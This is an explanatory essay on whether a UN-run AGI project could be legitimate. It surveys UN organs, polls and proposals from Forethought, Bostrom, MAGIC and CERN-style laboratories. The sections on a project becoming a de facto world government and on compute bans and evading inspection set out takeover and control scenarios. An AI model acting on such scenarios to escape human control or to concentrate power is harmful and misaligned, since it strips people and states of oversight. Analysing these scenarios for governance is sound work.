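# Could a United Nations AGI project be legitimate, and why does no international body lead AGI development?

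## What a UN-controlled AGI project would be, and who builds AGI now

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at the level of human experts or better. Several companies aim to build it, nearly all of them in the United States or China. An AGI could do the work of scientists, programmers, lawyers and military planners, and its owner could run as many copies as their computers allowed. At present these companies decide when AGI is safe to build, what work it may do and who may use it, subject to whatever their own governments require.

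Some people argue that an AGI built by one country or company would be unacceptable to everyone else, and that only an AI controlled by the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states, could be legitimate. Industry leaders share part of this worry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that no single person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that the most important decisions could not come from "labs in San Francisco alone". Altman asked governments to cooperate, but he did not ask for a UN laboratory. No such laboratory exists, and no international body leads AGI development.

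### AGI, transformative AI and frontier AI

People often use two other terms in place of AGI, and a proposal that confuses them will cover the wrong systems. AGI is defined by what a system can do. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and means AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, so whether a system qualifies depends on how it compares with others.

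A system can fit one of these terms without fitting another. One that only wrote software and designed chips might transform the economy without being AGI, while an AGI that was too expensive to run widely might take years to transform anything. Some AI is always at the frontier, so a rule for "frontier AI" applies from the first day but covers different systems each year. A rule for "AGI" applies only once somebody has decided that a system qualifies, and the drafters have to name who decides.

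A fourth word, "superintelligence", has recently become ambiguous. The Polish radio station RMF24 reported in *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, used it before the Security Council as the new official American term for AI in general. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI far beyond human ability. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used it in that sense in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which listed signs of "superintelligence" among the developments that might justify a new international agency. If a treaty used the word without defining it, the United States would interpret it differently from most other countries.

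### A UN laboratory, a joint laboratory and an inspectorate

People who call for "international control of AI" may have any of three arrangements in mind.

A UN-controlled AGI project would build AGI itself, and UN organs, or a body answerable to them, would make its main decisions. It would need its own engineers and compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. It would also hold the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Custody of the weights matters because anyone who copies them has the model.

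An intergovernmental AGI project is one that several governments sponsor and oversee, inside or outside the UN. A UN-controlled project is one kind, but six governments could also sign a treaty, pool their money and start work without the UN. The other 187 UN member states would not necessarily regard the resulting AGI as more legitimate than a company's.

An oversight agency sets standards and checks other developers but builds no frontier AI itself. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for this kind of supervision in September 2026, when he called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). If a leading company refused to take part, an oversight agency would have nothing to inspect, while a UN laboratory could still try to build its own system, however far behind.

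Much of the confusion comes from the institutions that people use as models. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that scholars have borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and CERN. The climate panel assesses research and publishes reports. The IAEA checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, does research with money and staff pooled by its member states. It is not a UN body. A "CERN for AI" would be a laboratory and an "IAEA for AI" an inspection agency, though people sometimes use the two phrases interchangeably. Natorski also cites a 2023 survey by Maas and Villalobos, who sorted 47 proposed AI institutions by function and treated joint research and the enforcement of restrictions as separate functions.

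A single proposal can still combine building, sponsoring and supervising AI. For example, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI suggested that a future mechanism for enforcing "red lines" might include CERN-like commitments to pool resources for research and share the benefits. Each function involves different legal powers and costs, so it helps to identify which one each part of a proposal would perform.

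### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

American and Chinese companies develop nearly all frontier AI. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent. The Chinese companies include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. These companies answer first to the US and Chinese governments, which disagree about international rules. At the Security Council, the United States opposed a global regulator while China called for stronger regulatory frameworks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

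AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. In July 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel also found that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026).

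The United States leads China by less than two to one in the number of notable models, but by five to one in computing power. Computing power is arguably the better guide to who can build the next generation, because the largest training runs need the largest machines, while a model can be notable without being near the frontier. The measure is still imperfect, since the ranking can only include machines that outsiders know about.

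No international decision gave these companies the task of developing AGI. They are able to do it because a handful of firms in a handful of countries hold all the main inputs, which the panel named as computing power, data and engineering talent. According to a UN News (2026) summary of the panel's findings, other countries often depend on technologies that they cannot build, inspect, audit or adapt to their own societies. Being unable to inspect them matters for an oversight agency as well as for a laboratory, because a state that cannot examine a model has to rely on others to tell it what the model can do.

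### What the UN's organs can decide

The UN is not a world government, and most of its organs can only make recommendations. Its founding treaty, the 1945 Charter of the United Nations, divides powers among them as follows.

| Organ | Members and voting | What it can decide | What it can only recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All member states, one vote each; two-thirds majority on important questions, including the budget | The UN budget, each state's share of it, and the creation of subsidiary organs | What states should do about any matter within the Charter |
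| Security Council | 15 states, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States; nine votes needed, with a veto for each permanent member | Binding measures against a threat to peace, from sanctions to armed force | Terms for the peaceful settlement of disputes |
| Secretariat | The Secretary-General and an international staff who may take no instructions from governments | Day-to-day administration, and which threats to bring to the Security Council's attention | Policies, for states to accept or ignore |
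| Specialised agencies | States that have joined each agency's own treaty, under its own voting rules | Whatever that treaty allows | Whatever the treaty leaves to its members |

The General Assembly could, in principle, found a small UN AI laboratory by majority vote and fund it by a two-thirds vote, and no state could veto either decision. Article 22 of the UN Charter lets the Assembly establish any subsidiary organ it deems necessary for its functions, and Article 17 lets it divide the UN's expenses among the members. But it cannot order a company to hand over its model weights or a state to halt a training run on its territory.

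The Security Council could, in principle, order a state to do that. It would first have to determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace existed. It could then decide on measures such as the interruption of economic relations, and Article 25 would bind every member to carry them out. But any of the five permanent members can veto a substantive decision, and they include the United States and China, which host nearly all frontier developers. Article 2(7) also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures ordered by the Council. A permanent member that considered the licensing of its own companies a domestic matter could therefore veto any measure that would override that claim.

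Governments create each specialised agency by a separate agreement, and a second agreement links it to the UN. Examples are the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The IAEA has its own statute and reports to the UN, but it is a related organisation, not a specialised agency in the Charter's sense. The advantage of creating an AGI project by treaty is that states can give it powers the Assembly does not have, but the treaty binds only the states that join it.

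### What the UN has on AI

Secretary-General António Guterres convened the first of the UN's recent bodies on AI, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, for twelve months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in their personal capacity. Under its terms of reference, the body could "undertake analysis and advance recommendations" and was required to respect national, regional and industry prerogatives. It was also invited to describe the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI.

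In its final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI declined to recommend an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement. It wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one, and that member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The prospect of uncontrollable systems might change its view, as might the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a responsible human, company or state. But it warned that a response to a threat that had already emerged might come too late. The report's most ambitious spending proposal was a global fund for shared computing, data and tools in countries that lack them, which stopped well short of frontier AI. The body called it unrealistic to promise access to compute that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggled to acquire.

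In September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to a wider resolution, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, all 193 member states committed to greater cooperation on AI (Stokel-Walker 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*) and decided to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, which is typical of international work on AI. Natorski finds that this work has mostly produced soft law, meaning commitments without legal force, and that states keep the decisive say over how to carry them out.

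The UN General Assembly created the two permanent-looking bodies on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. Under the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The members synthesise existing research in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the Panel's first meeting, Guterres told them that their work was scientific, whereas the earlier advisory body's had been policy-oriented (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

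The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other interested parties that lasts up to two days. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026 with delegations from 163 countries. It ended with an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The second will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments on priority areas. The Center thinks the inclusiveness that makes the forum legitimate also makes agreement on substance harder, a tension any universal body would face.

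Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue is set up to build, license or stop an AI model. Building one would take engineers, chips and a great deal of money, but the UN General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", plus voluntary contributions. A licensing authority must be able to demand information and refuse permission. The Panel works from existing research, has no right to enter a laboratory or test an unreleased model, and may not prescribe anything. The Dialogue cannot order a model stopped, because it is "a platform to discuss" cooperation and share lessons, with no procedure for a binding decision. Both mandates also exclude military AI, so a defence ministry's AGI programme would fall outside even the Dialogue's discussions.

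The AI for Good Global Commission, a newer ITU forum, has more than 40 founding members, including people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. At its first meeting, in July 2026, it called for action on trust, access and practical uses of AI. The Security Council, the only UN organ that could bind states, has held several meetings on AI since 2023. RMF24 reported that the latest, in September 2026, ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. Nighat Dad, who sat on the 2023 advisory body, told Stokel-Walker that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

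The Assembly may reconsider the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the review was the only point when states could give them "more teeth", by which he meant work on norms and principles. Any member state can propose a new Assembly resolution on AI before then, but it would only recommend what states should do.

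## Is UN control the only kind the rest of the world would accept?

People who say that only a UN-controlled AGI project could be legitimate are making two claims. The first is the moral claim that no company, country or group of countries has the right to make decisions this big for everyone else. The second is a prediction that people and governments outside the United States and China would reject control by anyone but the UN. A survey can test the prediction but cannot settle the moral question.

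### The argument step by step

The moral claim rests on four premises.

1. AGI will affect everyone, including people who live far from the laboratory and never use it.
2. People whom a decision affects this deeply have a right to a say in it.
3. A project run by one company or one country gives outsiders no say.
4. The UN is the only body that includes all states.

The conclusion is that only UN control of AGI is acceptable.

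Parts of this argument appear in several places. In the forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B., writing as a citizen of neither the US nor China, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under an AGI loyal to either government and sees no obvious reason to favor one over the other. The post expresses an outsider's complaint about exclusion but does not call for UN control. An American who replied wanted a new world government with an elected parliament rather than the UN.

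Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed a different approach, with common safety protocols, risk assessments before release and an international agency to oversee frontier AI, according to an article in IPS Journal (2026). Companies would still build the models, under the agency's supervision.

### Consent, fair procedure and good results

Normative legitimacy means having the right to rule, judged by moral standards. Perceived legitimacy means that the people and states concerned accept the rule as rightful. An institution can have one without the other, as with a popular dictator or a fair court that is widely hated.

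Political philosophers usually base an institution's right to rule on the consent of the people it rules, on fair procedures that give the people it affects a hearing and treat them as equals, or on results that protect those people's interests better than the available alternatives would. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research agenda, argues that a satisfying democratic theory must cover both procedure and outcomes. It also allows that the affected public might have its say through representatives. The case for the UN depends on such representation, because individuals have no vote there.

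Every member state accepted the UN Charter when it joined, but in doing so none agreed to an AGI project. If the General Assembly founded a laboratory by majority vote, the outvoted states would have consented only to the voting rule. A new treaty could secure consent to the project itself, but only from the states that signed it.

Whether UN control would be procedurally fair depends on which organ is in charge. The General Assembly hears every member, whereas most states have no seat on the Security Council and no veto. Apart from the representatives of member countries, no women and nobody from the Global South or civil society spoke at the Council's September 2026 meeting on AI, according to an article in IPS Journal.

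The results are harder to judge, since the UN has never run a frontier AI laboratory. If its laboratory were slow or easy to steal from, it could serve the world's population worse than a competent national project would, even if every state had a seat on its board.

### Testing the premises

AGI would almost certainly affect everyone. It would compete with workers in every country, and an accident with it might spread across borders.

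What philosophers call the all-affected principle holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Without limits, the principle would support UN control of American interest rates, which affect borrowers all over the world, and hardly anyone wants that. Defenders can limit it to effects that are severe, hard to reverse and impossible to avoid. AGI could well meet that stricter test, but only some decisions about it would. Outsiders have a strong claim to a say in whose orders the system follows, whether its owners may use it against other states, and when it is safe to release, but almost no claim to a say in which chips the laboratory buys. The principle therefore supports a share in certain decisions rather than control of the whole project.

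Outsiders also have some say in a company's project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that foreign governments can buy shares in AI companies, regulate AI products on their own territory and put diplomatic pressure on the host government. But these powers do not cover the decisions that matter most. For example, a Kenyan regulator has no power to stop a training run in Texas, even though it can ban a chatbot in Kenya.

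The UN is the best-known of several organisations that almost every country has joined. The police organisation INTERPOL has 196 member countries, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants, has 193. Both are independent of the UN, and states could create another body like them. The UN also leaves out Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

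The conclusion also does not follow from the premises. Even if the UN were the most inclusive body available, it would be the best choice only by that standard, and other choices could still be acceptable. People routinely accept institutions that they could imagine being fairer, including their own governments.

### Who has a seat now, and whom people trust

Good evidence supports the complaint about exclusion. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major international AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Most of the 118 are in the Global South. These initiatives produced principles and declarations, so the finding is about who helps write the rules, not who builds AI. It also doesn't establish what the absent governments want, since some might prefer a UN forum and others might be content with an invitation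 to the existing initiatives.

Surveys come closer to measuring perceived legitimacy. For *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries in 2025, including 28,333 outside the United States, whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The medians across the 25 countries were as follows.

| Whom Pew asked about | Trust (%) | Do not trust (%) |
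|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country | 55 | 32 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

The first row comes from Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025) and the other three from its *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). They support half of the prediction, because people in most places trust neither leading AI country. There is weaker support for the other half, because even in the countries outside the EU, where people have no vote in it, a median of 48 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI. Trust in the United States also varied by country, and at least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted it.

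Those tables do not include the UN, so its standing has to be judged from more general polls. Pew's *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports on 45,658 interviews conducted between February and May 2026. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 55 per cent viewed the UN favourably and 37 per cent unfavourably. Views varied widely by country: 72 per cent of Kenyans and Indonesians had a favourable view, compared with 36 per cent of people in Japan, 32 per cent in Turkey and 18 per cent in Israel. Favourable views had risen only in Sri Lanka since Pew last asked, and had fallen in ten countries, most sharply in Nigeria, from 80 to 63 per cent in a year. A Rockefeller Foundation poll of over 35,000 adults found that 58 per cent trusted the UN, according to Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters*.

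A person can like the UN for its food aid and still not want it to run an AGI laboratory. Zhang and Dafoe's *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted to develop and manage AI responsibly. The UN ranked low, alongside American governments. The survey is eight years old and covers only the United States, one of the two countries whose dominance outsiders fear.

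More recently, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) compared national and international regulation directly, surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), who wrote the rules (governments or technology firms) and their level (national or international), so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed people's choices.

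Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it prioritised safety rather than innovation. Their preference for international over national regulation was about a quarter as large. It was clear in five of the countries, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents favoured national regulation. Respondents gave even the less popular options an average rating above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. This counts against the prediction, since people who prefer international rules do not necessarily reject national ones. However, the proposals concerned regulation, and "international" could have meant the UN or any other group of states.

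Only Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked who should operate the most capable systems, which is closer to the question of who should run an AGI project. In March and April 2025 they asked 2,000 American adults to choose from a list that included the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership and a multinational partnership. The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who picked a form of management chose one of the two partnerships. A multinational partnership might mean the UN or half a dozen allies, and the question did not distinguish between them.

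Americans are also less supportive of international arrangements that would reduce American control. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 83 per cent of Americans surveyed supported slowing AGI development until the risks were better understood. Respondents were almost evenly split when the question mentioned international coordination, and support fell further when coordination meant giving up some American control.

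None of these surveys tests whether UN control is the only kind people would accept. To test that, a pollster would have to describe several AGI projects, such as one run by the UN, one by a coalition of democracies, one by an American company with foreign shareholders and one by the respondent's own government, and ask whether each is acceptable rather than which is best. The prediction would hold if most people outside the United States and China accepted the UN project and rejected all the others. A designer relying on the prediction should commission that survey first, and put the same question to governments, since they would sign the treaty.

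### If the first AGI project became a world government

If AGI is just another powerful product, outsiders can live without a say in its design, as they do with aircraft and operating systems. The case for including everyone is much stronger if whoever builds AGI first ends up ruling everyone. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that has studied international AGI projects, explains how that might happen.

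Every AGI project has to decide which instructions and values its system will follow. If the developers know how to make an AGI follow them reliably, the project's governing board would by default make the final decision. The board would then control both the AGI and any systems the AGI built.

Forethought thinks that if AGI speeds up AI research so much that AI far beyond human ability soon follows, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival. With those powers, it would be a world government in practice, even if its founders had set it up as a research laboratory, and it would hand power back only if it chose to.

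In that case outsiders could no longer protect themselves from foreign technology by doing without it. A state can ban a foreign product, but it could not opt out of a world government. An agreement that states signed after the project had won would also mean little, because they could no longer safely refuse. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously therefore has to settle the question of inclusion before AGI exists.

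Forethought says the likelihood of one project gaining a decisive lead depends on how fast the acceleration is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. If several developers reached AGI within a few months of one another, perhaps none of them would gain such a lead. Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up in charge, because its own government could seize it first. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. They would find it harder to restrain a project run by several governments, whose members would have more military power and might contain the entire chip supply chain.

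This last point is a problem for supporters of UN control, because a project backed by all 193 member states would have no powerful state left outside to restrain it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list a joint AI megaproject as one way to steer the use of compute, but also warn that controlling compute can centralise power. Universal membership would make a world government more legitimate, but also harder to resist if a faction captured it. The possibility of a de facto world government is therefore a reason to include everyone and to divide power inside the project, but it does not show that the UN's existing organs would divide that power well.

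### Unelected governments and a coalition of democracies

UN seats belong to governments, many of which were not freely elected. Giving North Korea's government a vote, for example, would not give North Koreans a say. It could even harm them if their rulers used a share in AGI to tighten their hold on power.

Defenders of the UN can reply that even an unelected government shares some interests with its people, such as not being subject to a foreign AGI, and that excluding it would leave its citizens with no representative at all. The exclusion could affect more than a third of humanity, because the classification that Lundgren and Tallberg use counts China as a closed autocracy and India as an electoral one. These replies justify giving unelected governments a say in how other countries use AGI against them, but they are much less convincing as a reason to hand those governments the system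 itself.

Forethought, by contrast, prefers a coalition of democratic countries to a UN-led project, though it describes its conclusions as weakly held. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Forethought considers such a coalition more feasible, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council and less likely to make concessions to authoritarian states. It also considers the coalition less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to a race or a conflict. It admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

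One reason to accept the injustice is feasibility. The United States would have to give up a great deal of power to a global body, and Forethought fears that pressing it to do so could lead it to go ahead alone. Outsiders would then have less influence than a coalition would have given them.

Forethought also uses arithmetic to infer that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding autocracy. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it only by about ten. This may be a fair way to estimate how many different values a project would reflect, but it does not answer the objection of the people left out, which is that nobody asked them. The nine founders have roughly 760 million inhabitants, so about nine people in ten would live outside the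 founding group.

Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people overall approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. It concludes that global democratic control might raise the risk of authoritarian rule. This is a serious argument about results, but the founders could guard against members voting for tyranny by putting certain powers beyond the reach of any majority. A coalition would need the same protection against its own members.

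### Shares in place of seats

Bostrom would instead include outsiders through share ownership. Under his open global investment model, one or more companies build AGI, and people, funds and governments worldwide buy shares that give them part of the profits and some votes. The host country regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. Bostrom argues that this is close to the present situation and relies on property law that already works, so it would need no new world institution.

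Bostrom supports the claim to fairness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If the US government took over AGI development and all Americans had equal stakes, about 96 per cent of humanity would have none, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. By the same formula, Forethought's nine founding countries would score about 0.91 if all their inhabitants had equal stakes, so a coalition of rich democracies would be about as unequal as an open stock market. A project in which every person had the same stake would score 0, but the UN would not achieve that either, because each state has one vote in the Assembly regardless of population.

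The comparison makes the investment model look better on control than it is. Bostrom suggests that some shares might carry one vote each and others a thousand, with the second type perhaps reserved for founders and other key parties. If only 1 per cent of the shares were of the second type, they would carry 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says that his numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be spread widely, but the model doesn't require this.

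He accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but says they might have even less under the realistic alternatives, a private company or an American government project. Under his model, national governments, charities and even a fund controlled by the UN could hold shares on their behalf. He grants that a UN-run project would be more inclusive. But he objects that the countries and investors who now hold power have little reason to agree to one, and that international organisations are often too slow to compete.

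This is a promising way to spread income but a weak way to give people the say they have a right to, because it turns that right into something they have to buy. A Bangladeshi farmer with no savings is as exposed to AGI as a Norwegian pensioner whose national wealth fund owns shares, but only the pensioner has someone voting on her behalf.

### Would inclusion without UN control be enough?

The rest of the world could have a say without UN control, but neither of these alternatives gives it enough of one. Countries outside Forethought's coalition would get cheap access to AI, some equity and promises to respect their sovereignty if they stopped training frontier models. These would be good results if the coalition kept its word, but they do not amount to consent, and outsiders would have little power to enforce the coalition's promises. Bostrom's shareholders would have votes, but possibly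 not enough to change anything, and the host government would still write the rules.

In both cases, the excluded countries have no power to refuse. A designer could give them this power by letting a company or coalition build the AGI but requiring a separate treaty body, open to every state on the same terms, to approve the gravest decisions. These would include changes to whose orders the AGI follows and any use of it against another country. Bostrom mentions a technical version in which a group of countries hold cryptographic keys, and a large enough share of those countries can halt the data centres by withholding their signals. If the keyholders came from every region, countries outside the project would have more power over AGI than a seat in the General Assembly gives them now.

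The treaty body would not have to belong to the UN, but it would have to settle questions that the UN already has procedures for, such as which territories count as states and who represents a country when two governments claim to. Its founders could save years of argument by adopting the UN's membership list and its decisions on credentials, though this would exclude Taiwan, which has no UN seat.

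## Deciding whether the body builds AGI, supervises others or forbids it

A treaty body could approve or refuse the most serious uses of AGI without building AGI itself. Its founders could go further and let it run the only laboratory permitted to train the most capable systems. They could also have it test what companies build, or make sure that nobody builds AGI. They need to settle this mandate before the voting rules, because it determines how much power the votes control and what the founders must ask of the companies already building the most advanced systems.

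### One laboratory and a ban on frontier training elsewhere

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the most demanding mandate. Member states would set up one highly secure laboratory and ban all other advanced AI development. The ban would apply to any training run above a fixed compute limit, for which they suggest 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

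In its first years, the laboratory would try to make models at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model in 2023) easier to interpret and keep within limits. It would move on to more capable models only after proving these safe, and would stop if it could not. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first products to be scientific results, such as new medicines, which members could share at almost no cost.

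If an international laboratory took over AGI development, companies would have to stop training frontier models, although they could still sell narrow systems for tasks like medical imaging or fraud detection. Since 2023 they have trained models far more capable than GPT-4, and a ban on new training runs would leave those models in use. The laboratory would therefore have to obtain them from the companies or start with less capable models.

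The laboratory needs the ban because, as Hausenloy and colleagues accept, safer designs carry a "safety tax" and unsafe systems would win in open competition. If companies could keep training, one would probably reach AGI first, and the laboratory's safety methods would arrive too late to matter. Hausenloy and colleagues also don't think it would be enough to let companies train freely and audit the finished models, because a system might improve rapidly during training, before any auditor had seen it.

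They set political feasibility aside, but suggest that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and later combine those bans in a treaty. The bans would need to take effect before a laboratory opened, because otherwise it would be just another competitor.

The plan could also fail after the treaty was in force. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten. They also want the laboratory to vet its research before sharing it, even with member states, because a method that makes small models more capable could make large ones more dangerous. Most members would then have to trust the laboratory's account of what it had built. The laboratory would also have an unrivalled lead, which Forethought fears could turn a project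 into a world government.

### Why the ban needs inspection

Every government would be tempted to break the ban, because a secret project's only competitor would be the international project, which would be deliberately slow. A state that complied while others cheated would give up its companies' lead without becoming safer. Few states would take that risk unless they could check on one another.

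Hausenloy and colleagues would start with cloud-computing providers, which already track the size of training runs for business reasons. Governments would order them to block any run above the limit. This would work for developers who rent their computers, but a state or company with its own data centre could avoid the block by not reporting a run. The paper therefore also proposes a directory of advanced chips and export controls against countries that stay out or break the rules. In 2023 the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and perhaps only 30, could assemble enough compute for a leading model, so inspectors would have had few organisations to check.

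The list would get longer as algorithms improved. Suppose better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability every year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²³ in a little over three years. The limit would have to fall at the same rate, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller data centres.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most use a compute threshold, but at very different levels, so drafters have no agreed figure to copy.

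| Operations in training | Proposal or law | What applies above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Treaty drafted by Miotti and Wasil | International cap on compute |
| 10²³ | Treaty proposed by Bilge | Development only in a joint laboratory, and by nobody above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁴ | MAGIC | Development only in MAGIC |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | International regulation |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI, a campaign group | International regulation |
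| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Classification as a model with systemic risk |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's executive order, since revoked | Reports to the US government |

The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest. MAGIC's limit is a tenth of the EU's, so it would stop companies from training any new model in the EU's systemic-risk class, along with many smaller ones.

### A shared research centre

People who propose a "CERN for AI" disagree about what the centre would do with its pooled resources.

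Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wants companies and countries to merge their frontier work into one civilian project. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* describes four steps. The members would first design secure chips and data centres, so that nobody could steal what they built later. They would then do safety research together, test one another's models and agree on how much risk to accept. The third step would be to combine their compute and engineers to build AI well beyond human level, and the fourth would be to distribute weaker versions of it around the world. The first years would therefore produce better security and safety research rather than a new frontier model.

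Brundage would let companies commit gradually. One might contribute 1 per cent of its compute, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3 per cent. Each could also make its promise conditional on enough others joining. He thinks companies might agree to avoid nationalisation or harsh regulation, though he suspects they would need special permission under competition law.

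Brundage's project would need a large lead over everyone else so that it could slow down whenever it ran into a safety problem. But it would have that lead only if most of the leading companies joined, and a single strong company that stayed out could eliminate it, as could China. He would rely on the surveillance and espionage that governments already use to monitor outsiders, and he leaves open whether competing with the project would be illegal. As the project came closer to AGI, its members would probably want a ban for the same reason as MAGIC's founders, and would then need inspectors too.

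He also describes how the project could fail from within, by becoming a slow bureaucracy or concentrating power in a few hands. A member with a secret AI programme could also vote for delays in order to catch up. One of his remedies is to leave some decisions to people chosen at random, who would have no competing project to protect.

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other leading company agreed to one. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he said he thought so, and described an international version of CERN in which the best researchers would take "the final steps" to AGI together, with help from philosophers, social scientists and economists. He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

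His centre would have nothing to do until AGI was close, and it would then require every leading company to stop competing just when winning was worth most. Somebody would also have to decide when the final steps had begun, and a company that believed it was ahead would have a strong incentive to deny that they had.

The most modest version would be a research centre that studies the safety of other developers' models and builds no frontier AI. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, sees some value in this. The centre could spend its first years producing tests, auditing tools and datasets that companies have little commercial reason to produce. It could also give academics an alternative to working for the companies. However, the companies would have to give it access to their best models and training data, which they may refuse to do unless the law requires it. If they shared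 only what they chose to, and only after a delay, the centre's research would always lag behind current risks.

### A laboratory that takes over above a set level of risk

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a plan written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, combines a laboratory with licensing. A framework convention is a treaty in which states agree on broad aims first and negotiate detailed obligations later in separate protocols, as they did on climate change. An early protocol on safety would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the world.

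1. If the risk is negligible, no common rules apply.
2. If it is manageable, developers and users need a licence. National authorities can issue it, but under common standards, which could include outside safety tests and protection of the model weights against theft.
3. If it is tolerable, only an international joint laboratory may develop and run the system.
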